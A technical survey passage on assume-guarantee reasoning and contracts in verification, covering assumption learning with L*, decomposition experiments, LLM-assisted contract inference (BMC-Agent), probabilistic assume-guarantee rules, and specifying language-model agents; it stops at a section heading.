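Software engineers probably know the word "contract" from design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed for the programming language Eiffel. As Incer Romeo describes it, each method has a precondition and a postcondition, as in Hoare's triples, and a class can also have invariants, which must hold regardless of any assumption. A subclass may weaken the assumptions and strengthen the promises of the class it replaces, as in refinement. But Meyer's contracts concern the beginning and end of a computation. Kastenbaum and colleagues note that this is impractical for systems with physical parts, whose variables keep changing.

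Interface automata, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001, describe how components exchange signals over time. A single state machine expresses both the assumption and the guarantee by specifying which inputs a component accepts in each state and which outputs it may send. For example, a sensor's automaton might accept "read" only after "calibrate". The missing transition for an early "read" expresses the assumption that the environment won't send one.

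Incer Romeo describes the composition of interface automata as optimistic, because a designer may combine two components as long as some environment lets both operate. For example, a display might send "read" too early if a user presses a certain button. The designer may still combine it with the sensor, since both can operate in an environment where nobody presses the button before calibration. Refinement uses a game in which inputs count as moves by an opponent. Interface automata therefore represent who controls each signal, which plain pairs of sets do not represent.

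To cover these different theories, Benveniste and colleagues developed a meta-theory in which a contract is a set of legal environments and a set of correct implementations. It defines refinement, conjunction, composition and quotient without prescribing a notation for contracts. Theories that fit its definitions inherit its general results, including that components can be developed independently. Neither triples nor pairs of sets of behaviours can limit the average response time over all possible runs. Incer Romeo's hypercontracts can express such limits because they use properties of whole sets of behaviours. They also cover security requirements, such as keeping secret inputs from affecting public outputs.

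### Constraining a design and proving a property

Some developers of contract frameworks object to treating contracts as a form of assume-guarantee proof. They use contracts to constrain, reuse and replace implementations, whereas a verifier uses assumptions to derive a property of the whole system.

Proofs and design contracts have different needs. For a proof, an assumption only has to be true of the neighbours as they are, strong enough for the component's check to succeed, and simple enough to save work. The verifier can discard it afterwards. A design contract has to remain valid when suppliers change their parts, so it needs a refinement relation that composition preserves. It also has to be realizable and refer only to things the supplier can observe. Finally, it determines how much freedom each supplier has. In the pipeline from the first section, any bound on y from 32 to 35 completes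 the proof. As a design contract, a bound of 35 lets the supplier of M1 use the whole margin, while a bound of 32 leaves it to the supplier of M2.

But the separation is not complete, since a carmaker that checks a composite against a system contract is also proving a property of the whole system. Refinement is enough for replacing one sensor with another. To guarantee that the fan will always cool the machine, the carmaker must also show that the assumptions hold, and if they are circular, it needs an argument that the composition formula does not provide.

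## Finding assumptions and measuring what decomposition saves

A carmaker can write contracts before the parts exist, but someone verifying a finished system has to find assumptions that fit the existing components. In the numerical pipeline from the first section, an upper bound of 40 on y was too weak for M2's check to succeed, and a bound of 20 was too strong for M1 to meet. An assumption can also be so detailed that it saves no work. The assumption "x is between 0 and 10, and y = 3x + 2" would have passed both checks, but it repeats everything M1 does.

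Amla, Emerson and colleagues (2001) listed generating auxiliary assertions and splitting up the task among the main obstacles to compositional checking. As long as people had to write assumptions by hand, each experiment needed an expert, which also made it hard to measure whether the method saved any work.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

In 2003, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu published a method that finds assumptions automatically. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes the method and its later extensions. Components are finite state machines with named steps, such as "send". Two components take shared steps together and all other steps separately. The method covers only safety properties.

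It uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for reconstructing an unknown state machine. L* needs to be told whether the unknown machine allows particular sequences of steps and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, L* also needs a sequence on which the two machines differ.

Here the unknown machine is the component's weakest assumption, which allows exactly the environment behaviours under which the component satisfies its guarantee. Nobody has to know this assumption in advance, because a model checker can test whether it allows a given sequence by running the component in an environment that performs that sequence and looking for a violation.

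When L* proposes an assumption A, the model checker first checks the component under A. If this check fails, A is too weak, and L* receives a sequence that A should have excluded. If it succeeds, the model checker tests whether the neighbour satisfies A. If so, the proof is complete. If the neighbour violates A, the model checker tests whether the violating sequence makes the component break its guarantee. If it does, the system has a real error. Otherwise A was too strong, and L* receives the sequence as one that A should allow.

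### Two rounds on a small channel

Păsăreanu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a communication channel with two components, Input and Output. Input repeats the steps *input*, *send*, *ack*, while Output repeats *send*, *output*, *ack*, so they share *send* and *ack*. The system should alternate between *input* and *output*, starting with *input*. The verifier checks Input under an assumption about *send*, *output* and *ack*.

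L* first queries very short sequences. A lone *output* is bad because it can happen before any *input*. A lone *send* is harmless, and so is a lone *ack*, because Input never reaches the point where it could accept the *ack*. The first proposed assumption, A1, therefore allows *send* and *ack* in any order but never *output*. Under A1, Input fails its check on the sequence *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*. The environment has acknowledged the data without producing any output, so Input accepts a second item too early. L* learns that the assumption must exclude "*send*, *ack*".

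The second proposal, A2, has two states:

| State of A2 | *send* | *output* | *ack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to "data waiting" | forbidden | stay |
| Data waiting | return to start | return to start | forbidden |

Input passes its check under A2, and Output satisfies A2, so the proof is complete after two rounds. If Output had sent *ack* before *output*, the model checker would have found that Output performs "*send*, *ack*", which makes Input break the guarantee, and the method would have reported a real error.

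If we replace Output with a version that accepts several *send* steps before it produces an *output*, the new version can perform *send*, *send*, *output*, which A2 forbids. But Input waits for an *ack* after its first *send*, so this sequence never happens in the real system. The guarantee therefore holds, and A2 was too strong. After two more rounds, L* finds the weakest assumption, and both checks succeed.

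Each proposal has more states than the one before. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals, so the search always ends. It can also end early, as it did with A2 and the original Output. But the number of questions about single sequences grows roughly with the square of n, and each one requires a run of the model checker. The search therefore takes little computation only if a small assumption is enough.

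### Trying every way to split a system in two

Automatic learning let researchers test the method on many systems and many ways of splitting them. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) divided each system into two subsystems in every possible way. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and compared the results with those from checking the whole system at once. They then added more copies of repeated tasks to see which approach could handle larger systems.

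Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and in those cases the system was only a few sizes larger. The researchers called these results discouraging.

This is strong evidence because the study tried every two-way split, so a poor result can't be blamed on an unlucky choice of split. Chiron, a graphical user interface examined in an earlier version of the study, has eight modules in its smallest configuration, and these can be divided into two groups in 127 ways. A poor result could still be due to the learning method, or to using two parts instead of more.

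Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the 2006 version of the study more favourably. It covered four properties of a simulated gas station and nine of Chiron. They write that for most of these properties, learning performed better than whole-system checking and found assumptions with a single state. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a large saving at one system size may not let the method check much larger systems. If each additional task triples the number of states, a method that needs a tenth of the memory can handle only two more tasks.

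### Smaller interfaces

One response was to shrink the interface that the assumption describes. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a server that lets two clients take turns using a resource. The clients and the server share eight steps, because each client can request, receive a grant, receive a denial and cancel. An assumption about all eight steps needs eight states, but one about only grants and cancellations needs three and is still enough to prove that the clients never use the resource at the same time.

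A proof with the smaller interface is still valid, but an error report may be false. If the assumption leaves out the second client's cancellations, the model checker finds a grant to the second client followed by a grant to the first, and reports that both have the resource, even though the full sequence contains a cancellation between the two grants. Alphabet refinement starts with the steps mentioned in the property and tests each reported error against the full interface. If the error is false, it compares the two sequences, adds steps that differ, and starts learning again.

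Refinement often helped a great deal. For the gas station with three customers, split into two parts, the original method had built an assumption with 177 states when it hit the 30-minute limit. With refinement, eight states were enough and the run took 2.7 seconds. But for one Chiron property with four artists (the modules that draw the interface), refinement saved only one state and increased the time from 28 to 154 seconds.

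Păsăreanu and colleagues also compared refinement with whole-system checking, this time separating the systems into more than two parts. They had deliberately chosen some of the properties that had been difficult for learning. The table shows the largest sizes they tested, together with the next smaller size for the Mars rover software:

| System | Learning with refinement | Whole-system checking |
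|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB, 46.9 s | 6.3 MB, 0.8 s |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 7.8 MB, 6.6 s | 13.4 MB, 1.2 s |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | did not finish | 15.7 MB, 1.5 s |
| Mars rover software, 5 users | 19.0 MB, 35.2 s | 14.2 MB, 27.7 s |
| Mars rover software, 6 users | 47.1 MB, 91.8 s | ran out of memory |

Whole-system checking was faster in every case that it finished. Learning used less memory in some of the larger cases, and it succeeded with six users, when whole-system checking failed. This gain occurred in one system at the largest size tested, which fits the finding by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke that such gains are rare.

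### Regrouping the parts

The same experiments show how much depends on the split. For Chiron, Păsăreanu and colleagues tried two arrangements, both with refinement. One grouped the modules into two large components, with the event dispatchers on one side and everything else on the other. The other arrangement separated the modules one at a time and learned an assumption at each stage. With five artists, the results were:

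| Property | Two large components | One module at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | did not finish | 4 states, 6.6 s |
| Property 2 | 3 states, 18 s | did not finish |

So the better split can differ between two properties of the same system. A verifier can regroup the designer's modules into new components before checking, a step known as recomposition. Regrouping hides the exchanges within each group, so the assumption doesn't have to describe them, but it makes the components larger.

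Finding a good arrangement also takes work. Păsăreanu and colleagues separated modules one at a time, after listing all possible orders and choosing the one with the smallest interfaces. Some larger systems had too many orders to list, so for those they reused the order from a smaller version. They also mention that Nam and Alur automated choosing the split in 2006 with hypergraph partitioning, which looks for groups with few connections between them.

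### Learning assumptions for a circular rule

The learning method above uses a non-circular rule, so its assumption must cover everything the neighbour can do at the interface, including behaviour that never occurs in the assembled system. In the channel example, the modified Output forced L* to allow for double *send* steps that Input never takes. A circular rule can avoid some of this work, but it needs two compatible assumptions.

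Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automated such a rule in work supervised by Orna Grumberg and Sharon Shoham, with examples and baseline code from Păsăreanu. To prove that M1 ∥ M2 satisfies a property P, the algorithm has to find two state machines, g1 and g2, for which:

1. M1 keeps to g1 for at least one step longer than the run keeps to g2.
2. M2 keeps to g2 for at least one step longer than the run keeps to g1.
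3. Every sequence that both g1 and g2 allow satisfies P.

Every run of the system satisfies both g1 and g2, by induction over steps as in the first-violation argument. The rule is also complete, because M1 and M2, restricted to suitable steps, can serve as g1 and g2.

If g1 forbids a second *send* before an *ack*, the check of the modified Output doesn't restrict what Output does after a double *send*. In general, g2 only has to describe how M2 behaves alongside M1, so it can be much smaller than an assumption that covers M2 in every environment.

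The algorithm must adjust the two machines together. Suppose the check of M1 fails because M1 can perform a sequence s followed by a step a, where g2 allows s but g1 doesn't allow s followed by a. Either removing s from g2 or adding s followed by a to g1 would eliminate the counterexample. The algorithm records both options as the constraint "g2 excludes s, or g1 includes s followed by a" and passes all the constraints so far to a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula.

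The solver looks for the pair with the fewest total states and allows more states only if no smaller pair satisfies the constraints. The algorithm never records a constraint that would exclude a working pair, so no pair that satisfies the rule has fewer total states than its final pair. The search always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample.

Abd Elkader compared the algorithm with the established method that learns a single assumption for the non-circular rule. In every example, g1 and g2 together had fewer states than the single assumption, and the circular method was significantly faster on the larger examples. This is good evidence that circular rules can reduce the size of assumptions, a possibility that Namjoshi and Trefler's translation between circular and non-circular proofs had left open. But being faster than another compositional method doesn't show that the algorithm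 is faster than whole-system checking, which was the faster method in most of the 2008 experiments.

### Splitting the search for an invariant

The methods above explore the states of finite systems. Decomposition might also help verify protocols for any number of machines, where no finite search covers every case. To verify such protocols, Dardik and Kang need an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every step, and implies the desired property. Inductive invariants for large systems are hard to find because every possible step of the system has to preserve them.

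Dardik and Kang split a protocol into components with contracts and look for a separate invariant for each component. Only that component's steps need to preserve its invariant, given the assumption. The conjunction of the local invariants is then an inductive invariant for the whole system. They used an existing tool, Endive, to search for both whole-system and component invariants.

Their first case study was the full two-phase commit protocol, with its unreliable network. Endive found an invariant for the whole protocol in 34.8 seconds. It took 15.4 seconds for the resource managers, 30.4 seconds for the network and 6.1 seconds for the transaction manager. Most of the difficulty remained in the network component, so running the three searches in parallel is only about 13% faster than the single search. Running them one after another takes 52 seconds, about 50% longer than the single search.

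The second case study was a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol. It succeeded on one of three components, in 19.8 seconds, and failed on the other two, for which Dardik and Kang wrote invariants by hand. The clearest benefit was a shorter proof. The machine-checked proofs for the three components have 372 steps in total, compared with 1,686 for the proof of a handwritten invariant for the whole system. One contract includes the condition that each term of office has at most one leader. The election component guarantees this and the log component assumes it, so an engineer could replace the election scheme without redoing the proof about the logs.

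Dardik and Kang made all the splits and contracts by hand, and the running times don't include this work. The study also covers only two protocols. It shows that good contracts can make proofs shorter, but a verifier still has to find the contracts.

### Language models that propose contracts

In ordinary software, the contracts are often implicit in the code. For example, a function might read four bytes from memory without checking that they are available, because every caller checks first. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) presents BMC-Agent, which uses language models to recover such contracts. BMC-Agent treats each function as a component, with a precondition as its assumption and a postcondition as its guarantee.

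A language model reads the function and some of the code that calls it, then proposes a contract. Another model chooses which errors to look for and how far to search. A bounded model checker then checks the function up to a limit on how many times each loop repeats, so a successful check covers only runs within that limit. The checker can replace a called function with a stub, a stand-in that may return anything the called function's postcondition allows.

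For the function that reads four bytes, the language model might first propose only the precondition that the memory address isn't null. The model checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available. BMC-Agent then tests whether any caller in the program could cause this, partly with the model checker and partly by writing and running a small program that tries to reproduce the error. If no caller could, the language model proposes a stronger precondition, that four bytes are readable, and the function passes.

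The loop resembles assumption learning with a language model in place of L*, except that the language model's proposals are not guaranteed to converge. BMC-Agent therefore limits the number of attempts and records any remaining cases as unresolved.

The main danger is that a strong enough precondition makes any counterexample disappear, just as every component satisfies every guarantee under the assumption "false". BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to test whether the callers it has found satisfy the new precondition, and requires the precondition to allow at least one input. On VibeOS, a small operating system written largely with AI assistance, BMC-Agent attempted 611 refinements and rejected 95 proposed changes. Sun and colleagues also define a stricter condition, under which a change may hide another counterexample only if validation has also judged that one spurious. BMC-Agent does not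 enforce this condition because the model checker doesn't list every counterexample.

On 29 Linux driver programs that contain a known reachable error, the standard model checker CBMC found the error in 10 by itself and in 18 when BMC-Agent directed it. With a second model checker, ESBMC, the number rose from 10 to 15, though ESBMC used a different search mode when it ran alone. On 27 smaller tasks, CBMC performed the same with and without BMC-Agent, proving 18 of the 20 safe programs safe and finding all seven errors. In those tasks BMC-Agent had included the code of every called function, so it was effectively checking the whole program at once.

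The driver result is the strongest evidence here that splitting a program can extend what a model checker reaches, but it concerns finding errors, not proving their absence. It also measures the whole package, including the choice of settings and the handling of counterexamples. Sun and colleagues removed some parts of the package in a test on 47 VibeOS functions with 11 known defects, all of which the full system had found:

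| Version | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|
| Full system | 11 |
| Without running programs to reproduce errors | 7 |
| With fixed model-checker settings | 2 |
| Without the final audit of whether an error is realistic | 1 |

The full system automatically gets a perfect score on this test because its own findings define the list. No version removes only the contracts, so the test doesn't show how much the contracts contribute. It does show that the results depend heavily on the audit, in which a language model makes many of the judgements.

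On all 600 VibeOS functions, BMC-Agent, which checks code with a solver, reported 43 possible defects, and manual review confirmed 21. FM-Agent, which uses a language model for the checking as well, reported 120, of which 20 were confirmed. BMC-Agent produced far fewer false reports, but FM-Agent found six defects in which a function broke its documented contract or did things in the wrong order, and BMC-Agent found none of this kind. The BMC-Agent runs took 14.1 hours in total and cost an estimated $90, extrapolated from the 43% of model calls with recorded usage.

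Sun and colleagues also submitted 42 fixes to Linux based on BMC-Agent's findings, and maintainers have merged 14. The merges independently confirm that those defects were worth fixing, but they do not show how many defects the tool missed.

Within a program, BMC-Agent can test an inferred precondition against the callers it finds. But another program could call the function that reads four bytes and pass it a shorter buffer. The successful check doesn't cover that case, so the precondition remains an assumption about callers outside the program.

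## Guarantees that hold only with some probability

The rules and contracts described so far require a component to meet its guarantee in every run in which its assumption holds. Many components can't, because networks lose packets, sensors misread, and people who check code overlook some mistakes. Often a verifier can show only that such a component fails rarely. But one failure may break a neighbour's assumption, and the neighbour's own guarantee then no longer applies, so it isn't obvious how reliable the whole system will be.

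### Adding up the error rates

Suppose a system has n components in a fixed order, and each component's assumption follows from the guarantees of earlier components and the assumption about the outside world. A component errs in a run if its assumption holds but its guarantee doesn't. Suppose also that each component errs with probability at most ε, and that the outside world behaves as assumed.

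1. If the system's guarantee fails, at least one component's guarantee has failed.
2. Take the earliest such component in the order. All the guarantees before it held, so its assumption held too.
3. That component has therefore erred.

The system can thus fail only in runs where some component errs. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent, so the system fails with probability at most nε.

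If each of 20 components errs 1% of the time, the system succeeds at least 80% of the time, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so assuming independence would raise the guarantee by only two percentage points. The 80% bound is exact if no two components ever err in the same run. It is far too low if all 20 rely only on the outside world and always err together, because the system then fails only 1% of the time.

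If the components have different error rates, the verifier adds those rates to the probability that the assumption about the outside world fails. A system of 20 components that must succeed 99% of the time can allow its components an average error rate of 0.05%.

The derivation needs the fixed order. The two copying processes with the guarantee "eventually 1" have no such order, and the system fails every time because both variables stay at 0. Both error rates are still zero, because a process doesn't err when its assumption is false.

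### Loops that run for a limited time

For safety properties of components that depend on each other in a loop, the first-violation argument goes through the steps in order instead of the components. A component errs at a step if all guarantees held at every earlier step and the component breaks its own guarantee at that step. If any guarantee fails during a run of T steps, some component erred at the first step where a guarantee failed. With n components, there are nT pairs of a component and a step, so if the probability of an error is at most p for each pair, the system fails with probability at most nTp.

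When two components run for 50 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of error per step, the probability of at least one error is at most 2 × 50 × 0.1% = 10%. If the errors were independent, it would be about 9.5%.

The per-step error rate must hold after every history in which no guarantee has failed, so an average over test histories isn't enough. Suppose a component errs 10% of the time after one particular kind of history and never otherwise. If that history precedes 1% of the tested steps, the measured rate is 0.1%. But a neighbour might produce that history before every step, and the component would then get through 50 steps without an error only about 0.5% of the time.

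The bound also grows with the length of the run. At 500 steps it reaches 100% and becomes uninformative. A tighter bound can't solve this for endless runs, because a component that has a 0.1% chance of erring at every step, whatever has happened before, will eventually err with probability 1.

### Inputs in testing and inputs from neighbours

Both bounds use the error rate in the assembled system. A tester usually measures a different rate, on inputs the tester has chosen. Neighbouring components may send other inputs, or the same ones in different proportions, without breaking the assumption.

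For example, the fan controller that always sends y + 4 watts never errs in tests with a perfect simulated sensor, but it disturbs the real sensor at a reading of 52, which its assumption allows.

The tester can still get a bound by limiting how much the inputs change. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in the assembled system as it was in testing. For an input x, let t(x) be its probability in testing, s(x) its probability in the system, and e(x) the probability that the component errs on it. Then:

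error rate in the system = sum of s(x) · e(x) ≤ k × sum of t(x) · e(x) = kε.

With k = 10, a measured error rate of 1% becomes a bound of 10%. The bound on the chance that at least one component fails is then 20% for two such components and 100% for ten, which guarantees nothing. The tester would have to show an error rate of 0.1% for each component to recover the 80% success rate for 20 components. No k is large enough for the fan controller, because a reading of 52 had probability zero in testing.

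The calculation assumes that e(x) is the same in both settings, so the input has to include everything that affects the component. If the component and its neighbour depend on the same faulty clock, the state of the clock is part of the input. If the component's behaviour depends on earlier messages, the input is the whole history, and k can grow quickly. When each message is up to twice as likely as in testing, a history of ten messages can be 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely.

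A tester can reduce k by testing on recorded outputs of the actual neighbours. But the result then depends on those neighbours, so replacing one may change k even if the replacement meets the same contract.

### Triples for probabilistic automata

Another approach is to prove a bound that holds however the neighbours behave. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) does this for probabilistic automata, which are state machines where each state may have several available actions. The model doesn't specify how likely each action is, but once an action is taken, the automaton moves to its next state with known probabilities.

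The probability of an event is defined only once a scheduler has settled the open choices. A scheduler is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. For a single component, the scheduler represents what neighbouring components might do.

The new triple holds if, under every scheduler for which the assumption A holds with probability at least a, the guarantee G holds with probability at least g. Unlike earlier triples, which concerned one run at a time, it relates the probabilities of A and G over all runs. Because the check covers all schedulers, it does not rely on a test distribution that neighbouring components could depart from.

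Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the triple with a controller that shuts down a device. When the controller detects a problem, it should send a warning and then a shutdown signal, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The device always powers down correctly after a warning but fails to do so 10% of the time without one.

The controller satisfies the assumption that the warning comes before the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.8. In the check of the device, the worst scheduler that meets this assumption omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device then fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. The exact figure for the two components together is also 98%.

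The additive bound would give only 80%, because it counts every missing warning as a system failure. The probabilistic triple gives a higher bound because it accounts for how the device behaves when its neighbour fails to send the warning.

To check a triple, a model checker searches for a scheduler that meets the assumption but makes the guarantee fail too often. For safety properties, this search is a linear programming problem, solvable in time polynomial in the size of the component combined with the small automata that describe A and G.

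### Why the neighbours may depend on each other

The non-circular rule has the same form as before. If M1 provides A with probability at least a, and M2 provides G with probability at least g whenever A holds with probability at least a, then M1 ∥ M2 provides G with probability at least g.

The proof starts from any scheduler for the whole system and derives a scheduler for each component. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) explains that the derived scheduler picks each action with its conditional probability in the full system, given what the component has done so far. The component's actions then have the same probabilities when it runs alone as in the full system. The component's check covers every scheduler, including the derived one.

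The components may therefore influence each other in any way through the actions they share. But when two components take a shared step, the model draws their next states independently. If a power surge could disturb both at once, the modeler has to represent the surge explicitly, for example as another component.

A derived scheduler may also leave a component waiting forever while the others continue. This doesn't matter for safety properties, which an idle component can't violate, but it does for liveness. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, the extended 2013 version by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, therefore covers only fair schedulers, under which every component acts infinitely often with probability 1.

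The 2013 rules also cover averages over all runs, which the original triples could not express. For example, suppose a machine must complete two jobs. A slow job takes three seconds. A fast attempt takes one second but fails 10% of the time, and the machine then tries again. The controller requests one slow job in half of all runs, and all other jobs are fast. If the controller never switches the machine off and requests at most half a slow job per run on average, the machine finishes in at most 19/6 (about 3.2) seconds on average.

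### A circular rule that starts from solid ground

Sometimes M1 can meet its guarantee only with help from M2. For this case, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a circular rule with three premises:

1. M2 provides A2 with probability at least p2, without any assumption.
2. M1 provides A1 with probability at least p1, assuming premise 1's guarantee.
3. M2 provides G with probability at least g, assuming premise 2's guarantee.

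The conclusion is that M1 ∥ M2 provides G with probability at least g. The components rely on each other, but the proof starts from a property that M2 satisfies without any assumption about M1. The proof amounts to applying the non-circular rule twice, so it needs no induction over steps and holds for runs of any length.

This also limits what the rule can prove. The copying processes keep both variables at 0, but neither can guarantee "always 0" without relying on the other, so neither guarantee can be used in premise 1. If the processes also made occasional errors, the per-step bound would apply, but only for a limited number of steps.

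### Backups need independence

Another rule applies when the components share no actions and only one of them needs to succeed. If M1 meets its guarantee with probability at least p1 and M2 meets its guarantee with probability at least p2, then at least one guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain the benefit of independence with coin flips. If ten fair coins are flipped independently, the probability that at least one lands on heads is 1 − 1/2^10, or 99.9%. Without independence, the probability is only guaranteed to be at least 50%, since the coins might always land the same way. For the 20 components that all had to succeed, independence made a difference of two percentage points. It matters far more for backups, where only one component has to succeed, so the measured dependence between AI evaluators' errors is important wherever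 one evaluator is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

The rule published in 2010 also allows each component to have an assumption, but then multiplying the probabilities can give a wrong result. Suppose each component takes either a good or a bad action, chosen by the scheduler, and both assumes and guarantees that it avoids the bad action with probability at least 1/2. Both triples are trivially true. A scheduler that flips one fair coin to pick either two good actions or two bad ones meets both assumptions. The probability that at least one component takes the good action is then only 50%, but the rule gives a lower bound of 75%. The rule can therefore fail even when the components share no actions, if the assumptions allow a scheduler to coordinate them. Without assumptions, the multiplication is valid because each component's probability bound holds against every scheduler, including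 one whose choices depend on the other component's behavior.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared their method with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, on two protocols. In the consensus protocol, several processes use random choices to reach agreement, and an error means they haven't decided by a given round. K is a setting of the coin-flipping procedure the processes share. Zeroconf lets a new device choose a network address. In the first Zeroconf row, an error means the device chose an address already in use, and in the second, it means the device didn't finish in time.

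| Model | Whole system: highest error probability | Component by component: bound on it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 2 | 5.2%, in 78,955 s | 5.2%, in 376 s |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 20 | ran out of memory | 0.06%, in 472 s |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, in 592 s | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, in 108 s |
| Zeroconf, 4 probes, time limit 14 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, in 128 s | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, in 431 s |

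The consensus results are much more encouraging than the results from non-probabilistic studies of automatic decomposition. The second consensus model has about two billion states, and the compositional bounds for this protocol were exact in every case where PRISM finished. The Zeroconf proofs use the circular rule, and their bounds are looser. With eight probes, the bound is more than 9,000 times the true error probability. The bound is still small, so whether the looseness matters depends on the reliability the designer needs.

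These experiments used hand-written assumptions. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker later adapted L* to generate them in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*. In *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) point out that an earlier L*-based method used a sound but incomplete rule, so its search might never end. They obtained a complete rule by making the assumption a probabilistic state machine, which has to match every step of the component it stands for.

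### When the probabilities are uncertain

The rules above treat the probabilities inside each component as known. In practice, the controller's 20% chance of skipping a warning would be an estimate. Mertens and colleagues replace such numbers with formulas containing parameters, such as a sensor's error rate. A verifier shows that each component passes its check for a region of parameter values, and the conclusion holds for values that lie in all of the regions. The rules still cover all schedulers for safety properties and fair schedulers for the wider class.

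In one example, a sender collides with other traffic with probability below 0.1. Under that assumption, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets that bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. If all three statements hold throughout a region, the message arrives with probability at least 0.7 throughout that region.

The overlap may be smaller than necessary. In another example, with parameters p and q, the component checks establish the guarantee only for p up to 0.1, although the assembled system meets it for p up to 0.25, whatever the value of q. Mertens and colleagues also prove that if raising a parameter never makes any component's result worse, it never makes the system's result worse, provided that the change doesn't make a possible step impossible or an impossible step possible. A verifier can then check only the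 least favourable value. They left implementation and case studies to future work.

A parameter has one fixed value throughout a run. The per-step bound for loops also allows an error rate that changes with the history, as long as it stays below 0.1%. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) model this case in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* by giving each action a set of possible probability distributions. An imaginary opponent called nature picks one of them each time the component takes that action.

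The assume-guarantee rules remain sound if nature's choices can depend on the history and each set is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. For example, the range from 0 to 0.1% is convex, but a set containing only those two endpoints is not. The rules don't carry over directly if the sets are non-convex or if nature must make a single choice that applies throughout.

The likely reason is that deriving a scheduler for a single component averages over everything the neighbouring components may have done, and the average of two permitted distributions can lie outside a non-convex set. The 2025 paper also shows that deriving a component's scheduler from one without memory can produce one that needs memory. The same would presumably happen to nature's choices. The rules also don't carry over directly to a common shortcut that composes two components by multiplying the endpoints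 of their probability ranges.

### Probabilistic contracts

The algebra of contracts can also include probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a 2008 framework by Benoît Delahaye and Benoît Caillaud that applies probabilistic contracts to non-probabilistic models. In 2011, Delahaye, Caillaud and Axel Legay developed contracts for stochastic systems that cover reliability and availability. Reliability is the probability that a run satisfies the contract, and availability is the average share of time that the component satisfies it.

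If one component satisfies its saturated contract with probability at least α under every scheduler, and another satisfies its own with probability at least β, both do so with probability at least α + β − 1. This additive bound does not assume independence. For example, levels of 99% and 98% give at least 97%. If a supplier's component satisfies a stricter contract at some level, it satisfies the original at that level or higher, because every run that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the original.

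A high satisfaction level can be misleading, because a component satisfies a saturated contract whenever its assumption fails. Suppose a sensor's assumption holds in only 5% of test runs, and the sensor gives a wrong reading in all of those runs. It still satisfies its contract 95% of the time, but in a system where the assumption always holds, it would give a wrong reading in every run. This is the earlier problem of changed inputs, with k = 20 and a bound kε of 20 × 5% = 100%. A contract should therefore state the error rate among runs in which the assumption holds.

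Availability seems better suited to long runs, because one error doesn't make the whole run count as a failure. If each of two components satisfies its contract in 99.9% of steps on average, both do so in at least 99.8% of steps, however long the run. But when components rely on each other, a single error can make both assumptions false. Both components can then misbehave forever and still satisfy their contracts, so availability stays near 100% while the system no longer works. To prevent this, at least one contract has to require recovery, for example by requiring a component to behave correctly again within ten steps whatever its neighbour does.

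## Contracts for components that are language models

BMC-Agent used language models to propose contracts for ordinary functions, and a model checker then checked the code. The model checker can search a function's possible behaviours because the code determines which steps it can take from each state. This doesn't work when the component is itself a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and nobody has a description of it as a state machine small enough to explore. A verifier can observe individual runs of the model but can't show that all of its runs satisfy a guarantee.

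A language model's behaviour also varies between runs because it usually chooses each word partly at random. The same instructions can therefore lead to different plans, and a successful test covers only one of them. The error rates from the previous section still make sense, but they are hard to estimate. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, which violates the independence that standard statistical bounds require. If the developer replaces the model, the tester has to measure the rates again.

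People also state many guarantees in ordinary language, such as "only issue refunds that our policy allows". Before a program can check such a requirement, someone has to translate it into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking language-model agents and identifies this translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote valid statements in a formal planning language 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of them had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. The survey gives these figures its lowest certainty rating, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. But a checker that works from a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning may approve an unsafe plan.

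### Specifying, monitoring and proving

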